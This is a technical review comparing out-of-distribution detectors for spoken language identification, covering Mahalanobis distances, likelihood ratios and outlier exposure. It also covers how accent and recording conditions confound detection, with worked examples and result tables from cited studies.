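With nearest-neighbour scoring, the keyword spotter accepted 4.7% of vocal sounds, but the vocal-sound classifier accepted 53.7% of keywords. This is probably because a network trained on thirty-one words has to represent fine differences between speech sounds, and a cough matches none of those sounds. A network trained to separate coughs from sneezes does not need to represent words in any detail. An unfamiliar input's distance from its nearest neighbours therefore depends on both the sound itself and what the network has learned.

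The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. When Bukhsh and Saeed replaced their network with EfficientNet-B0, ODIN's average FPR95 on the keyword task rose from 20.0% to 41.0%, while that of nearest neighbours rose only from 17.0% to 19.6%. On vocal sounds, both methods improved, nearest neighbours from 43.9% to 16.7% and ODIN from 64.0% to 16.8%, so they performed almost equally well.

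## How do the language-identification methods compare with the general detectors?

Most methods for rejecting unknown languages have a close counterpart among the general detectors. Some use the same formula as their counterpart and differ only in the training data.

| Language identification | General detector | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest probability | Softmax score | None |
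| One Gaussian per target language | Mahalanobis distance | The identifier compares languages with one another, while the detector measures the distance to the nearest |
| Extra wide Gaussian for other languages | Relative Mahalanobis distance | Which data determine the wide Gaussian |
| Training on recordings in extra languages | Outlier exposure | A separate class for unknown languages, or equal probabilities for the known ones |
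| Indirect strategy | Learning from unlabelled deployment data | How the system finds the likely unknowns |

### The same threshold on confidence

Eyceoz and colleagues use a softmax threshold, which is the general baseline. The direct strategy of Yu and colleagues applies the same rule to the probabilities of other classifiers.

Language identification still relies on the highest softmax probability to reject out-of-distribution inputs. Fernandes and Choudhary (2026) tested only this score in *Anuvani-LID*, which describes an identifier for 22 Indian languages and Indian-accented English, trained on 54,643 hours of speech. AUROC was between 89% and 91% for music and for eight non-Indian languages, but 84% for Chhattisgarhi, a close relative of Hindi.

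Their smaller trial runs show that better identification can come with worse rejection. One training schedule, which first sampled all languages equally and then in their natural proportions, raised the average F1 score (a measure of identification accuracy) on familiar data from 95.8% to 96.4% but lowered the AUROC for unfamiliar audio from 84.0% to 79.8%. In the full training run, rejection was best after 200,000 of the 425,000 steps, while results on short and noisy recordings kept improving to the end.

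### The wide Gaussian and the relative distance

The Brno–Agnitio system of 2009 gave unknown languages a Gaussian of their own, wider than those of the target languages. Let x be a list of D numbers that describes a recording. For target language k, the log-likelihood is

log p(x | k) = −½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − μₖ) − ½ log|W| − (D/2) log 2π

and for the class of other languages it is

log p(x | other) = −½ (x − μ₀)ᵀ (W + B)⁻¹ (x − μ₀) − ½ log|W + B| − (D/2) log 2π

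As before, W is the variation within a language and B the variation between languages. The determinant |W| grows with the volume of the cloud. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the log-likelihood ratio:

log [p(x | k) / p(x | other)] = −½ [(x − μₖ)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − μₖ) − (x − μ₀)ᵀ (W + B)⁻¹ (x − μ₀)] + ½ log(|W + B| / |W|)

The part in square brackets is the relative Mahalanobis distance, provided that both methods use the same centres, the same W and a background covariance Σ₀ equal to W + B. In that case

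log-likelihood ratio = −½ RMDₖ(x) + c

where c does not depend on the recording or the language. The two scores therefore rank every recording in the same order.

Ren and colleagues describe their distance as equivalent to a likelihood ratio, and *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) gives the identity with its constant. Extending the identity to the 2009 system takes only the algebra above. A background fitted to all the training data automatically meets the condition that Σ₀ has the form W + B, because the covariance of a whole data set always equals the average covariance within its classes plus the covariance between their centres.

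Even the plain Mahalanobis distance is close to a likelihood ratio. An appendix to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) treats it as one in which unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere, so the background term is constant and only the distance to the known classes matters. Under that assumption, no other rule with the same rate of false rejections misses fewer unfamiliar inputs than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The same guarantee holds for the wide Gaussian if unknown languages are distributed that way. Choosing between the plain and the relative distance therefore means guessing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed.

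### Three languages on a line

An invented example shows how much these scores can differ for the same recording. Suppose a single number x describes each recording, and three known languages have centres at −3, 0 and 3, with W = 1 and B = 9. The class for other languages is then centred at 0 with a variance of 10.

A clip at x = 6 lies three standard deviations beyond the nearest language. Its log-likelihood, omitting a shared constant, is −4.5 under that language and −2.95 under the class for other languages. The log-likelihood ratio is −1.55, so the clip is more likely to be in some other language. A clip at x = 1.5 lies halfway between two known languages. Its log-likelihood is −1.13 under each and −1.26 under the class for other languages, which gives a ratio of +0.14.

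| x | Highest softmax probability | Energy, linear logits | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (centre of a language) | 98.9% | −4.51 | 0 | +1.60 |
| 1.5 (between two languages) | 50.0% | −0.69 | 2.25 | +0.14 |
| 6 (beyond all languages) | 99.9999% | −13.50 | 9 | −1.55 |

Softmax gives one language a probability close to 1 for the clip at 6, because the other two languages fit it even worse. A threshold of 0.8 on the highest probability would accept that clip and reject the one at 1.5. The likelihood ratio rejects the clip at 6 and accepts the one at 1.5. This is usually right, because about 7% of the clips in the language centred at 3 fall below 1.5, but only about one in 740 lies above 6.

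The energy score does worst here. The last layer of a neural network is linear, and it can produce these softmax probabilities from the logits 3x − 4.5, 0 and −3x − 4.5. The largest logit keeps growing as x moves outwards, so the clip at 6 has the lowest energy and looks the most familiar of the three. Using the full Gaussian log-likelihoods as logits would give the same probabilities, but the energies at 3, 1.5 and 6 would be −0.01, 0.43 and 4.50, which is the right order. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) makes the general point that energy computed from a classifier's logits need not follow the likelihood of the input. A real network transforms the sound heavily before its last layer, so unfamiliar clips may not land so far out.

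Softmax's one advantage is in detecting an unknown language that falls between two known ones. If such a language has its centre at 1.5 and the same spread as the known ones, the likelihood ratio accepts nearly all of its clips, because they lie where known speech is common. Any detector that checks only whether inputs lie there will also have difficulty. A softmax threshold of 0.8 rejects about 36% of the unknown language's clips, though it also rejects about 12% of clips in the known language at 3.

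### One best language or all of them together

Both Mahalanobis detectors score an input by its best class. That suits the question NIST asked in 2009, which was whether a recording was in one particular language. Adding up the likelihoods of all the known languages makes more sense for deciding whether a recording is in any of them. *Provable Guarantees* recommends this sum for the plain Mahalanobis distance, and shows that the log of the sum and the log-likelihood of the best class differ by at most log K for K classes, or about 3.1 for 23 languages.

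The two differ most when several languages fit equally well. Adding the two likelihoods raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.83 for the clip at 1.5 but barely changes it for the clip at 6. The ratio would also rise for a colloquial sentence that could equally well be Hindi or Urdu. In 2009, Brümmer and colleagues did something similar in their last stage, which weighed the likelihoods of all 24 classes together.

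Linderman and colleagues derive the same sum from a statistical model of clustering in which a new data point always has some chance of starting a new cluster. If class centres have covariance Σ₀ and members of a class vary around their centre with covariance Σ, an unseen class has covariance Σ₀ + Σ under the model. This is the same rule as W + B in the 2008 proposal behind the Brno–Agnitio class. Both methods also widen the Gaussian of a class with few examples, because its centre is uncertain.

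The relative distance ignores uncertainty in the estimate of a language's centre, even when that estimate comes from only five training clips, so it will tend to reject genuine speech in rare languages too often. Linderman and colleagues also found that the covariances of image classes differed by more than chance would explain. Models that estimate a separate covariance for each class, while sharing information between classes, helped mainly when the covariances differed and each class had few examples. These models seem worth trying on languages with little recorded speech.

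### What the extra languages add

The algebra does not determine which data should define the background. The 2009 system used 57 languages, 34 of them not targets, while the relative distance uses only the known languages.

If the background is fitted to K known languages, the relative distance depends on at most K − 1 independent directions, because the K language centres cannot differ from one another in more than that. In every other direction, the background has the same spread as the languages themselves, so the two terms of the relative distance cancel. For an identifier of seven languages with an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the relative distance depends on only six combinations of those numbers, the same ones that linear discriminant analysis would keep to tell the languages apart. This may help to explain why the relative distance beat softmax by so little in the image and genomics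 tests of Ren and colleagues.

Suppose each recording in the earlier example has a second number, y, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in all three known languages. A clip in an unknown language has x = 3 and y = 5. If the background is fitted only to the known languages, y cancels and the ratio stays at +1.60, so the detector accepts the clip. If the developer adds recordings in other languages, whose centres have a variance of 9 in y, the background variance in y rises to 10. The ratio then falls to −8.50, and the detector rejects the clip.

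The plain Mahalanobis distance would also flag this clip, because y alone adds 25 to the distance, but it cannot separate the directions that help detect an unknown language from the rest. Recordings in other languages can show which directions help.

Having few known languages also makes the background too narrow. A background fitted directly to balanced data from the three languages would have a variance of 7, which is 6 from the spread of the centres (−3, 0 and 3) plus 1 within each language. The example used 9 instead of 6 for the centres, the usual estimate for the wider population from which they are drawn. Using 6 raises the ratio at x = 6 from −1.55 to −0.96. With 57 languages, the two estimates of the centres' variance differ by less than 2%.

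Further differences limit the match. The 2009 system modelled lists of scores from several recognisers, whereas the relative distance usually works on a neural embedding. Brümmer and colleagues estimated W from all 57 languages and combined the likelihoods with stated costs and probabilities to reach a decision. The relative distance only ranks inputs until someone chooses a threshold.

Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which language recognition has used for years, could connect the two methods. It estimates a centre for each class and a covariance shared by all classes, which both Mahalanobis detectors need. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) uses PLDA in this way for a system that keeps learning new classes after its release. Nearest neighbours did not suit that system, which could not store its past data. Eyceoz and colleagues also used PLDA to add languages, but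 they used softmax for the rejection step. They could instead have computed a relative distance from their PLDA model.

### Learning from examples of the unknown

Using the 34 extra languages in the 2009 system was a form of outlier exposure, since the developers knew they were not targets. These languages helped define a separate class, whereas standard outlier exposure flattens the probabilities of the known classes.

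The indirect strategy of Yu and colleagues finds its examples in unlabelled recordings instead. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, developed a similar method for images, called SAL (Separate And Learn):

1. Train a classifier on labelled, familiar examples.
2. For each unlabelled example, compute the gradient, which is the change to the network's weights that training on the example would call for. Subtract the average gradient of the labelled examples.
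3. Find the direction in which the results are largest overall, and score each example by the square of its length in that direction.
4. Set a threshold that, for instance, 95% of familiar examples fall below, and treat the unlabelled examples above it as candidate outliers.
5. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled examples from the candidates.

Yu and colleagues took the same approach as SAL, except that they filtered by classification probability rather than gradients and added classes to the language identifier rather than training a separate detector.

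On an image dataset with 100 classes, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for an earlier method that also learned from unlabelled data. Its FPR95 was about 44.5 percentage points lower than that of a nearest-neighbour detector that used only familiar data. Du and colleagues note that outlier exposure needs a clean set of outliers, while SAL can use a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their set-up assumes that the unfamiliar inputs in the unlabelled data come from the same distribution as those in the test, an advantage that entrants in the 2015 language challenge apparently also had.

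The mixture must also contain enough unfamiliar examples. Suppose 23% of a service's 10,000 recordings are in unknown languages, about the same share as in the 2015 challenge. A filter that passes 95% of familiar recordings would wrongly select 385 of them as unknown, along with up to 2,300 recordings that are unknown, so as little as 14% of the candidates would be mistakes. If only 1% of the recordings were in unknown languages, the filter would select 495 familiar recordings and at most 100 unknown ones, so at least 83% of the "unknown" class would be speech in supported languages. Most services probably receive few recordings in unsupported languages, so they would need a stricter filter or a person to check the candidates.

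### Outlier scores on i-vectors

Behravan and colleagues compared several ways to detect unknown languages in the 2015 challenge's i-vectors. Their own score uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how differently two lists of numbers are distributed. It compares the share of each list that lies at or below a given value, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any value. For the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5, 6) it is 0.5, because half of the first list and none of the second is 2 or less.

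To score an unlabelled i-vector, they averaged the statistic between it and every i-vector of one known language. They repeated this for each known language and kept the lowest average as the score. If even the lowest average was high, the i-vector resembled no known language.

The rival detectors were early methods similar to the general ones. One used the distances to the nearest known i-vectors, as the nearest-neighbour detector of 2022 does with neural embeddings. Another used the distance to each language's mean. Behravan and colleagues had first rescaled the i-vectors to even out the variation within languages, which makes the ordinary distance to a mean the same as the Mahalanobis distance. A third, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the known data.

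Because the unlabelled set could not be used to check results, the test used the 50 labelled languages, with 30 treated as known and 20 as unknown. The new score gave a relative reduction in EER of 14% compared with nearest neighbours and 16% compared with the one-class machine. Errors were still frequent, as the best result, from combining the new score with the one-class machine, was an EER of roughly 20%.

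The statistic ignores the order of the numbers in an i-vector, so it treats (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) as identical, although each position stands for a different pattern of sound. This makes it surprising that the score works at all. It may also explain why combining the score with the one-class machine, which does use position, helped so much.

They then trained an out-of-set class on different sets of examples for the full challenge, where the score is close to the percentage of recordings a system gets wrong.

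| Examples for the out-of-set class | Number of i-vectors | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.23 |
| All labelled target-language data | 15,000 | 32.61 |
| Random selection | 1,067 | 32.11 |
| All unlabelled data | 6,431 | 31.23 |
| Selected by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score | 1,067 | 26.61 |

This table is close to a test of whether the background should include other languages. An out-of-set class built only from target languages, much like the background of the relative Mahalanobis distance, improved the score by 4.6 points, while one built from likely unknown languages improved it by 10.6. The classifier was a support vector machine, so the gains might differ with Gaussians. The examples selected for the second class probably came from the same unknown languages as the test, which would exaggerate their benefit. Even so, the smaller gain from target languages and the larger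 gain from other languages both fit the algebra.

The choice of filter seems to have mattered less. The basic indirect system of Yu and colleagues used a plain confidence threshold and improved on its closed-set version by 9.7 points. The two systems differed in other ways, but a gap of about one point gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate score.

### General detectors on unknown dialects

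In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Das, Vadi and colleagues (2023) tested general detectors on a modern speech encoder, wav2vec 2.0. They fine-tuned it to identify four dialects of English (Southern, Northern, Welsh and Scottish) and, separately, four of Spanish (Argentinian, Peruvian, Colombian and Chilean). The unknown dialects were Indian, American, Nigerian and Australian English, and Venezuelan and Puerto Rican Spanish.

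The paper's own detector uses all 12 layers of the encoder. In each layer, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from a recording to a single centre for all the training data, whatever the dialect. It then uses nearest neighbours to compare this list of 12 distances with the lists for the training recordings.

The comparison included six other methods on the same encoder. Among them, DOC gives each class a separate sigmoid score, OpenMax estimates the probability of an unknown class from unusual activations near the end of the network, and SNGP changes the network so that it outputs an uncertainty estimate with each answer.

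| Detector | AUROC, English | AUROC, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| DOC | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| Highest softmax probability | 63.8% | 63.5% |
| OpenMax | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.4% | 74.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| SNGP | 86.4% | 62.4% |
| Das and colleagues, 12 layers | 96.0% | 80.3% |

The strong English result may partly reflect differences in microphone, room or reading material, because the known dialects came from one collection of British and Irish speech and the unknown ones from two others. All the Spanish speech came from one collection, so the Spanish result of 80.3% is the safer estimate of how well the method detects an unknown dialect.

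The recordings may not explain the whole difference. Indian and Nigerian English may be easier to tell from British dialects than Venezuelan Spanish is from Colombian Spanish. The unknown English speech also came from only 12 speakers, so a few distinctive voices could have had a large effect on the results.

The pattern across detectors suggests that recording conditions played a part. Using all 12 layers gave an AUROC 16 points higher than the relative distance did in English, but only 5 points higher in Spanish. The early layers are closer to the raw sound and probably keep more information about the recording, which would help only where the recordings differ. SNGP came second in English but scored almost 13 points lower than the relative distance in Spanish, so a developer who relied on the English results alone could easily have chosen a poor detector.

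The two Mahalanobis distances performed almost equally well, as Ren and colleagues had often found with fine-tuned networks. Both did much better than softmax, by more than 11 points in Spanish. The English softmax AUROC is less reliable because it is inconsistent with the 13.4% EER that Das and colleagues also report. A detector with that EER must have an AUROC of at least 75%, so one of the two numbers is wrong.

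No published study appears to compare both families of methods on the same modern embeddings. Das and colleagues did not test a background built from other dialects or an equivalent of the indirect strategy. Behravan and colleagues worked with i-vectors, before most of the general detectors existed. Fernandes and Choudhary tested only softmax.

Such a comparison would not need a new model. Fernandes and Choudhary have released theirs, and researchers could calculate every score from its 256-number embeddings. Known and unknown languages would have to come from the same collections, so that no detector could succeed by recognising which collection a recording came from. Separate sets of unknown languages would be needed for shaping the background and for testing, or the methods that learn from other languages would have an unfair advantage.

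## Does a detector respond to the language, or to the accent and the recording?

An embedding reflects how a clip sounds, which depends on the speaker's voice and accent, the microphone, the room and the background noise as well as the language. A clip can therefore lie far from the training data for reasons unrelated to its language.

### What else an embedding contains

Training makes a language identifier keep the information that separates its languages, but does little to remove other information. Averaging over time even preserves some of this unwanted information, such as the microphone's effect, better than it preserves individual speech sounds. The sounds blur together in the average, while the microphone's effect remains because it is much the same in every slice of audio.

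*An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations* (2020) describes classifiers that could predict the recording room from embeddings designed to recognise speakers. A method for removing unwanted information made the microphone and the type of noise harder to predict, but not the room. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) examined 11 newer encoders. In the larger ones, information about the speaker reappeared in the deep layers, which researchers had expected to contain only linguistic content.

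The embeddings of both language identifiers and speaker identifiers also contain accent information, as Ghorbani and Hansen (2023) found in *Advanced accent/dialect identification and accentedness assessment with multi-embedding models*. *Flexible and Interpretable Accent Distance Measurements* (2026) classified accents with 67% accuracy from a speaker embedding alone.

According to *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), the encoder wav2vec 2.0 represents speech sounds, tones and speakers in directions that are largely at right angles to one another. When two effects are at right angles, the squared distance they produce together is the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unknown language moves an embedding 3 units away from the known languages and a bad telephone line moves it 4 units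 in another direction. The squared distance is then 9 for the unknown language on a good line and 16 for a known language on the bad line. Any distance threshold that rejects the first also rejects the second.

The Mahalanobis distance can correct this if the training data include many telephone lines. If the embeddings of familiar speech have a standard deviation of 4 in the telephone direction and 1 in the language direction, the bad line adds only 1 to the squared distance, while the unknown language still adds 9. If all the training speech came through one good microphone, the detector cannot make that correction.

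### Known languages with an unfamiliar accent

Kukk and Alumäe (2022), in *Improving Language Identification of Accented Speech*, measured the effect of accent under the same recording conditions, using Estonian speech from 20 native and 185 non-native speakers in one studio collection. An identifier trained on YouTube speech in 107 languages recognised Estonian in 99.6% of the native clips but only 51.8% of the non-native clips. Accuracy was lower for speakers who rated their own Estonian as weaker. It also varied with accent among native English speakers in another collection, from 100% for one speaker with no marked accent to 35% for one with a distinctive Indian accent.

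Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, looked at which languages identifiers predicted when they were wrong. When ECAPA-TDNN misidentified Dutch-accented English, it labelled it Dutch 82.6% of the time. When it misidentified Brazilian-accented English, it labelled it Portuguese half the time. The same thing happened in other languages. For example, Polish-accented German was often labelled Polish.

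Researchers suspected that language identifiers rely on short combinations of sounds, which a speaker carries over from a first language, and make little use of words and sentences. To test this, they cut clips of at least ten seconds into short blocks and played the blocks in reverse order. Half-second blocks leave individual sounds intact but scramble the sentence. With these, accuracy on English with non-US accents fell by 1.9% for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.9% for an MMS identifier, in relative terms. A third identifier, GEO, was first trained to predict where speech comes from. It was the most accurate of the three on accented speech when the blocks were in order, but its accuracy fell by 15.8% when they were reversed.

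The first two identifiers therefore seem to make little use of word order, although they may still use words, since many short words fit inside half a second. The explanation is incomplete in another way. If longer stretches of speech protect against accent errors, identifiers should do worse on shorter pieces. Bafna and Wiesner cut accented conversations into separate pieces and took a majority vote. ECAPA-TDNN did do worse with shorter pieces, scoring 51.5% with two-second pieces and 65.1% with eight-second pieces, but GEO did better, scoring 84.0% and 76.0%. Bafna and Wiesner think GEO had overfitted to long sequences in mainstream accents.

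To fix this, they transcribed the speech into phones, fed the phone sequence to a second network, and combined that network's output with the ECAPA-TDNN embedding. The table shows accuracy averaged over languages or accents.

| Test speech | ECAPA-TDNN | With phone sequences |
|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, mostly mainstream accents | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Non-native English, conversation | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Non-native English, Common Voice | 57.0% | 81.6% |
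| Non-native German and French | 68.4% | 76.0% |

Averaging the outputs of two separately trained networks gave smaller gains on accented speech but did not reduce performance on FLEURS. The paper's title overstates these results, because ECAPA-TDNN got more than half of the non-native English right, whereas a pure accent classifier would get almost all of it wrong. But the errors follow the accent closely enough that a service could easily mistake a customer's accented English for a different language.

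### Removing one direction from the embedding

In *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the MMS identifiers on three collections of non-native English. The largest identifier, MMS-LID-4017, labelled as English 14% of the clips in Svarah (Indian-accented speech), 57% in L2-ARCTIC and 93% in ALLSSTAR. Most of the wrong labels were the speaker's first language or a related or neighbouring one. For example, Hindi speakers' English was often labelled as Punjabi or Telugu.

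Kim and colleagues found that the embeddings of non-native English lie between those of native English and those of the speakers' first languages. They corrected for this without retraining the identifier:

1. Collect embeddings of native English and of native speech in the speakers' first languages, with no accented English.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its weights w define a direction in the embedding.
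3. Scale the direction to length 1: û = w/‖w‖.
4. Remove that direction from the embedding x of each new clip: x′ = x − (û·x)û.
5. Pass x′ to the identifier's original last layer.

If û = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 2), then û·x is 4.6 and x′ is (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along û.

Removing this direction from the embedding raised the share of clips labelled as English by 51 to 71 percentage points on Svarah and by 17 to 24 points on L2-ARCTIC, across five MMS identifiers. The share hardly changed on ALLSSTAR, where there was little to correct. Results on native speech barely moved, because the other directions still separate English from the other languages. Removing 20 random directions gave no improvement, so the gain came from removing this specific direction.

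The differences between the three collections are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues attribute them to accent strength, which they estimate from the probability that the speech recogniser Whisper assigns to its transcripts, treating a lower probability as a sign of a stronger accent. Noise and unusual vocabulary can also lower that probability, and the collections were recorded under different conditions.

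The experiment also did not directly test the rejection of unknown languages. Every test clip was in English or one of the speakers' first languages, all of which the identifier covered, and it always had to choose one of the languages it covered. Nobody computed a detection score before and after the correction.

The correction could make a detector accept unknown languages that it previously rejected. Suppose native English is centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and û points along the first coordinate. Accented English lies at (3, 0) and an unknown language at (4, 1). Their squared distances from native English are 9 and 17, so a detector with a threshold of 6 rejects both. The correction removes the first coordinate, which reduces the squared distances to 0 and 1, so the detector accepts both. Accepting accented English is the intended result, but the correction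 has also removed most of the evidence that the other clip isn't English. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far unknown languages differ from English in the remaining directions, which researchers could measure with the same embeddings.

### Known languages in unfamiliar recordings

Switching to a different collection of recordings can increase a language identifier's errors as much as an accent can. Dey, Saha and Sahidullah (2021), in *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition*, trained an identifier on one collection of Indian languages. Its equal error rate (EER) was 11.8% on that collection but 43.3% on another, close to the 50% of random guessing. The collections differed in their average frequency content and in how loud the speech was relative to the noise.

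Real speech collections differ in many ways at once, so Derrida and colleagues created the differences artificially. They took French, Spanish, German and Mandarin speech from Common Voice and made four versions of it: clean, with background chatter, with simulated wind, and with the distortion caused by recording too loudly. All four test sets contained the same 4,500 utterances, so only the sound quality differed. They fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 encoder on 4,500 training utterances from one condition at a time.

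| Trained on | Tested on clean | Chatter | Wind | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 92.1% |
| Chatter | 90.3% | 87.4% | 61.1% | 85.4% |
| Wind | 93.4% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Distortion | 94.8% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 92.9% |

Wind and distortion are equally new to the identifier trained on clean speech, but it gets 26% of the windy clips wrong and only 8% of the distorted ones. So how unfamiliar a condition is does little to predict how much harm it does. The effects also aren't symmetrical, since the identifier did fairly well on chatter after training on wind (82.6%) but badly on wind after training on chatter (61.1%).

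Derrida and colleagues also tried to make the embedding ignore the recording conditions. They trained on three conditions and tested on the fourth, with the same total amount of training speech. One method pulled the average embeddings of the conditions together. Another penalised embeddings from which a second network could recognise the condition. Average accuracy was 85.8% with the first method and 86.4% with the second, compared with 85.8% for ordinary training on the same mixture, so neither clearly helped.

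Fine-tuning the larger mms-lid-126 on several conditions raised its accuracy on a new set of background noises from 84.2% to 88.9%, but its accuracy on speech encoded with the LPC10 codec, also new, fell from 71.4% to 68.7%. Varied training recordings seem to help with conditions that resemble them and may not help with others.

Wang and colleagues tried to make a language identifier group different accents of the same language by training it to predict where each language is spoken. They described a language's location by its distances to 299 points spread over the globe. The network predicts these distances partway through its layers and feeds the prediction into the later layers. All English clips have the same target location, whatever the accent. The table compares identifiers trained only on YouTube speech.

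| Test speech | Without location | With location, best average |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Telephone | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Read aloud (FLEURS) | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Mixed sources | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Dialects and accents | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Parliament | 85.6% | 89.5% |
| Average | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Other settings did better on individual tests, with gains of up to 7.3 points on dialects and 5.6 points on parliamentary speech. However, Wang and colleagues tried 16 main versions of the method, and nine of them had a lower average than the identifier without location. They chose the best version using these same test results, so the true gain is probably smaller than the table shows. Adding training speech from all the tested sources raised the average much more, to 93.7%, but those sources were then no longer unfamiliar.

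These studies measured identification, so they show that recording conditions change the embedding enough to cause errors, but not how much they change a detection score. The best evidence on that comes from images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that detectors such as energy flagged artistic renditions of known objects more readily than photographs of new objects, even when the two sets looked about equally different from the training images. In one example, three detectors scored a familiar image as more familiar than 99% of the new-object images. When the image's appearance was modestly changed, the classifier still gave the same answer, but the image scored as more familiar than only 84% of the new-object images with energy and about 61% with the other two detectors. The softmax score was less sensitive to changes in appearance than the newer scores. If speech behaves similarly, replacing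 softmax with a newer score could make a detector more sensitive to microphones without making it much better at detecting new languages.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures are built into the approach. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues think no adjustment to the scores can change that.

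They argue against using distance because a classifier may not learn the features that separate a new class from the ones it was trained on. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. A language identifier trained on Swedish, Mandarin and Arabic would likewise not need features that separate Swedish from Norwegian.

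Even when the embedding contains the difference, it may be unclear which parts of the embedding a detector should use. Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to select the parts that detected them best, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The parts that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the directions that mattered could be identified only by using recordings in other languages.

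Confidence is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs, for two reasons. First, a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image that shows several objects, because the image has more than one right label. Separating such images from images of new objects gave an AUROC of only about 60%. Second, a classifier can give a confident answer to an unfamiliar input. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

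Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies. Outlier exposure lowered a classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in new conditions by more than 10%, because it trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs. Adding a "none of these" class worked only when the unfamiliar examples in training resembled those in the test. Zhang and Hansen had found much the same with languages.

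Some poor results in this field come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The example with the dogs doesn't have this flaw.

The argument is strongest against detectors that learn only from familiar data. Developers want the probability that an input is unfamiliar, which by Bayes' rule depends on how likely the input is under both the familiar and the unfamiliar distributions. The Brno–Agnitio system estimated this probability using both distributions, with 34 other languages standing in for unfamiliar input. The estimate was only as good as those languages were representative of the unfamiliar input the system would receive.

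### Predicting mistakes instead

A developer may not need to know where an input came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes that a monitor should flag the inputs on which the model is wrong. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the perfect monitor is

m(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 otherwise

If the aim is to catch mistakes, low confidence is useful as long as it predicts them, even if it doesn't indicate an unfamiliar input. When a closed-set language identifier is given an unknown language, catching mistakes and detecting unfamiliar inputs amount to the same thing, because every answer is wrong. The two aims differ for accented speech in a known language, where the accent may be unfamiliar but the identifier can still be right.

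Suppose a detector reacts to accent and rejects all non-native English. Out of 1,000 clips like those in Svarah, it would block about 860 wrong answers from MMS-LID-4017 and 140 right ones. Out of 1,000 clips like those in ALLSSTAR, it would block 70 wrong answers and 930 right ones. English is a known language, so all of these rejections are errors if the detector is meant to find unknown languages. If it is meant to predict the model's mistakes, rejecting these clips is useful for Svarah but harmful for ALLSSTAR.

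The choice of score also depends on the aim. In the earlier example with three languages on a line, the likelihood ratio accepted a clip halfway between two of them, while a softmax threshold rejected it. Accented English can likewise fall halfway between English and the speaker's first language. Accepting it is right if the aim is to detect unknown languages, but it is sensible to reject it if the aim is to predict mistakes, because the identifier is about as likely to be wrong as right.

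If a stronger accent moves the clip well into the region of another known language, neither score is likely to catch it. The clip then looks like ordinary Punjabi, because it lies close to the training data and the classifier answers confidently. Predicting mistakes is a more useful aim than detecting unfamiliarity, but Li and colleagues' objection still applies, because the monitor still depends on features that were useful for the classifier's training task.

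The mistakes also change with the model. After Kim and colleagues' correction, MMS-LID-4017 would label at least 65% of the Svarah clips as English, so a monitor tuned to its old mistakes would reject many clips that the corrected model gets right. A warning that an answer is probably wrong also doesn't show whether the speaker needs a different service because their language is unsupported, or a better identifier because their English is accented.

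### Separating language from everything else

Many experiments compare known languages in familiar recordings with unknown languages in unfamiliar ones, as in the English dialect test of Das and colleagues. A detector of languages and a detector of microphones would both do well. A sound test needs all four combinations:

| | Familiar recording conditions | Unfamiliar recording conditions |
|---|---|---|
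| Known language | should accept | should accept if the identifier still works |
| Unknown language | should reject | should reject |

The AUROC within each column measures the detector's response to language, because recording conditions are the same on both sides of the comparison. The AUROC within the top row measures its response to the recording. If the top-row AUROC is as high as the column AUROCs, a warning from the detector is weak evidence of an unknown language.

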